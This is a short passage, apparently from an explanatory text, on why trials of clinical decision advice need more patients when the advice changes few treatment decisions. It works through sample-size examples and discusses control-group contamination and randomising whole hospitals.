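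Trials also need more patients when the advice changes few treatment decisions. If a policy would reduce mortality from 15 to 12 per cent when physicians always followed it, a trial would need about 4,100 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the advice changed treatment for only a third of patients, and the average benefit was the same for them as for other patients, mortality would fall by just 1 percentage point and the trial would need about 39,000. If the same physicians treated both groups, they might also apply what they had learned from the advice to control patients, which would shrink the difference further. Randomising whole hospitals or units avoids this, but such a trial usually needs even more patients because those in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.
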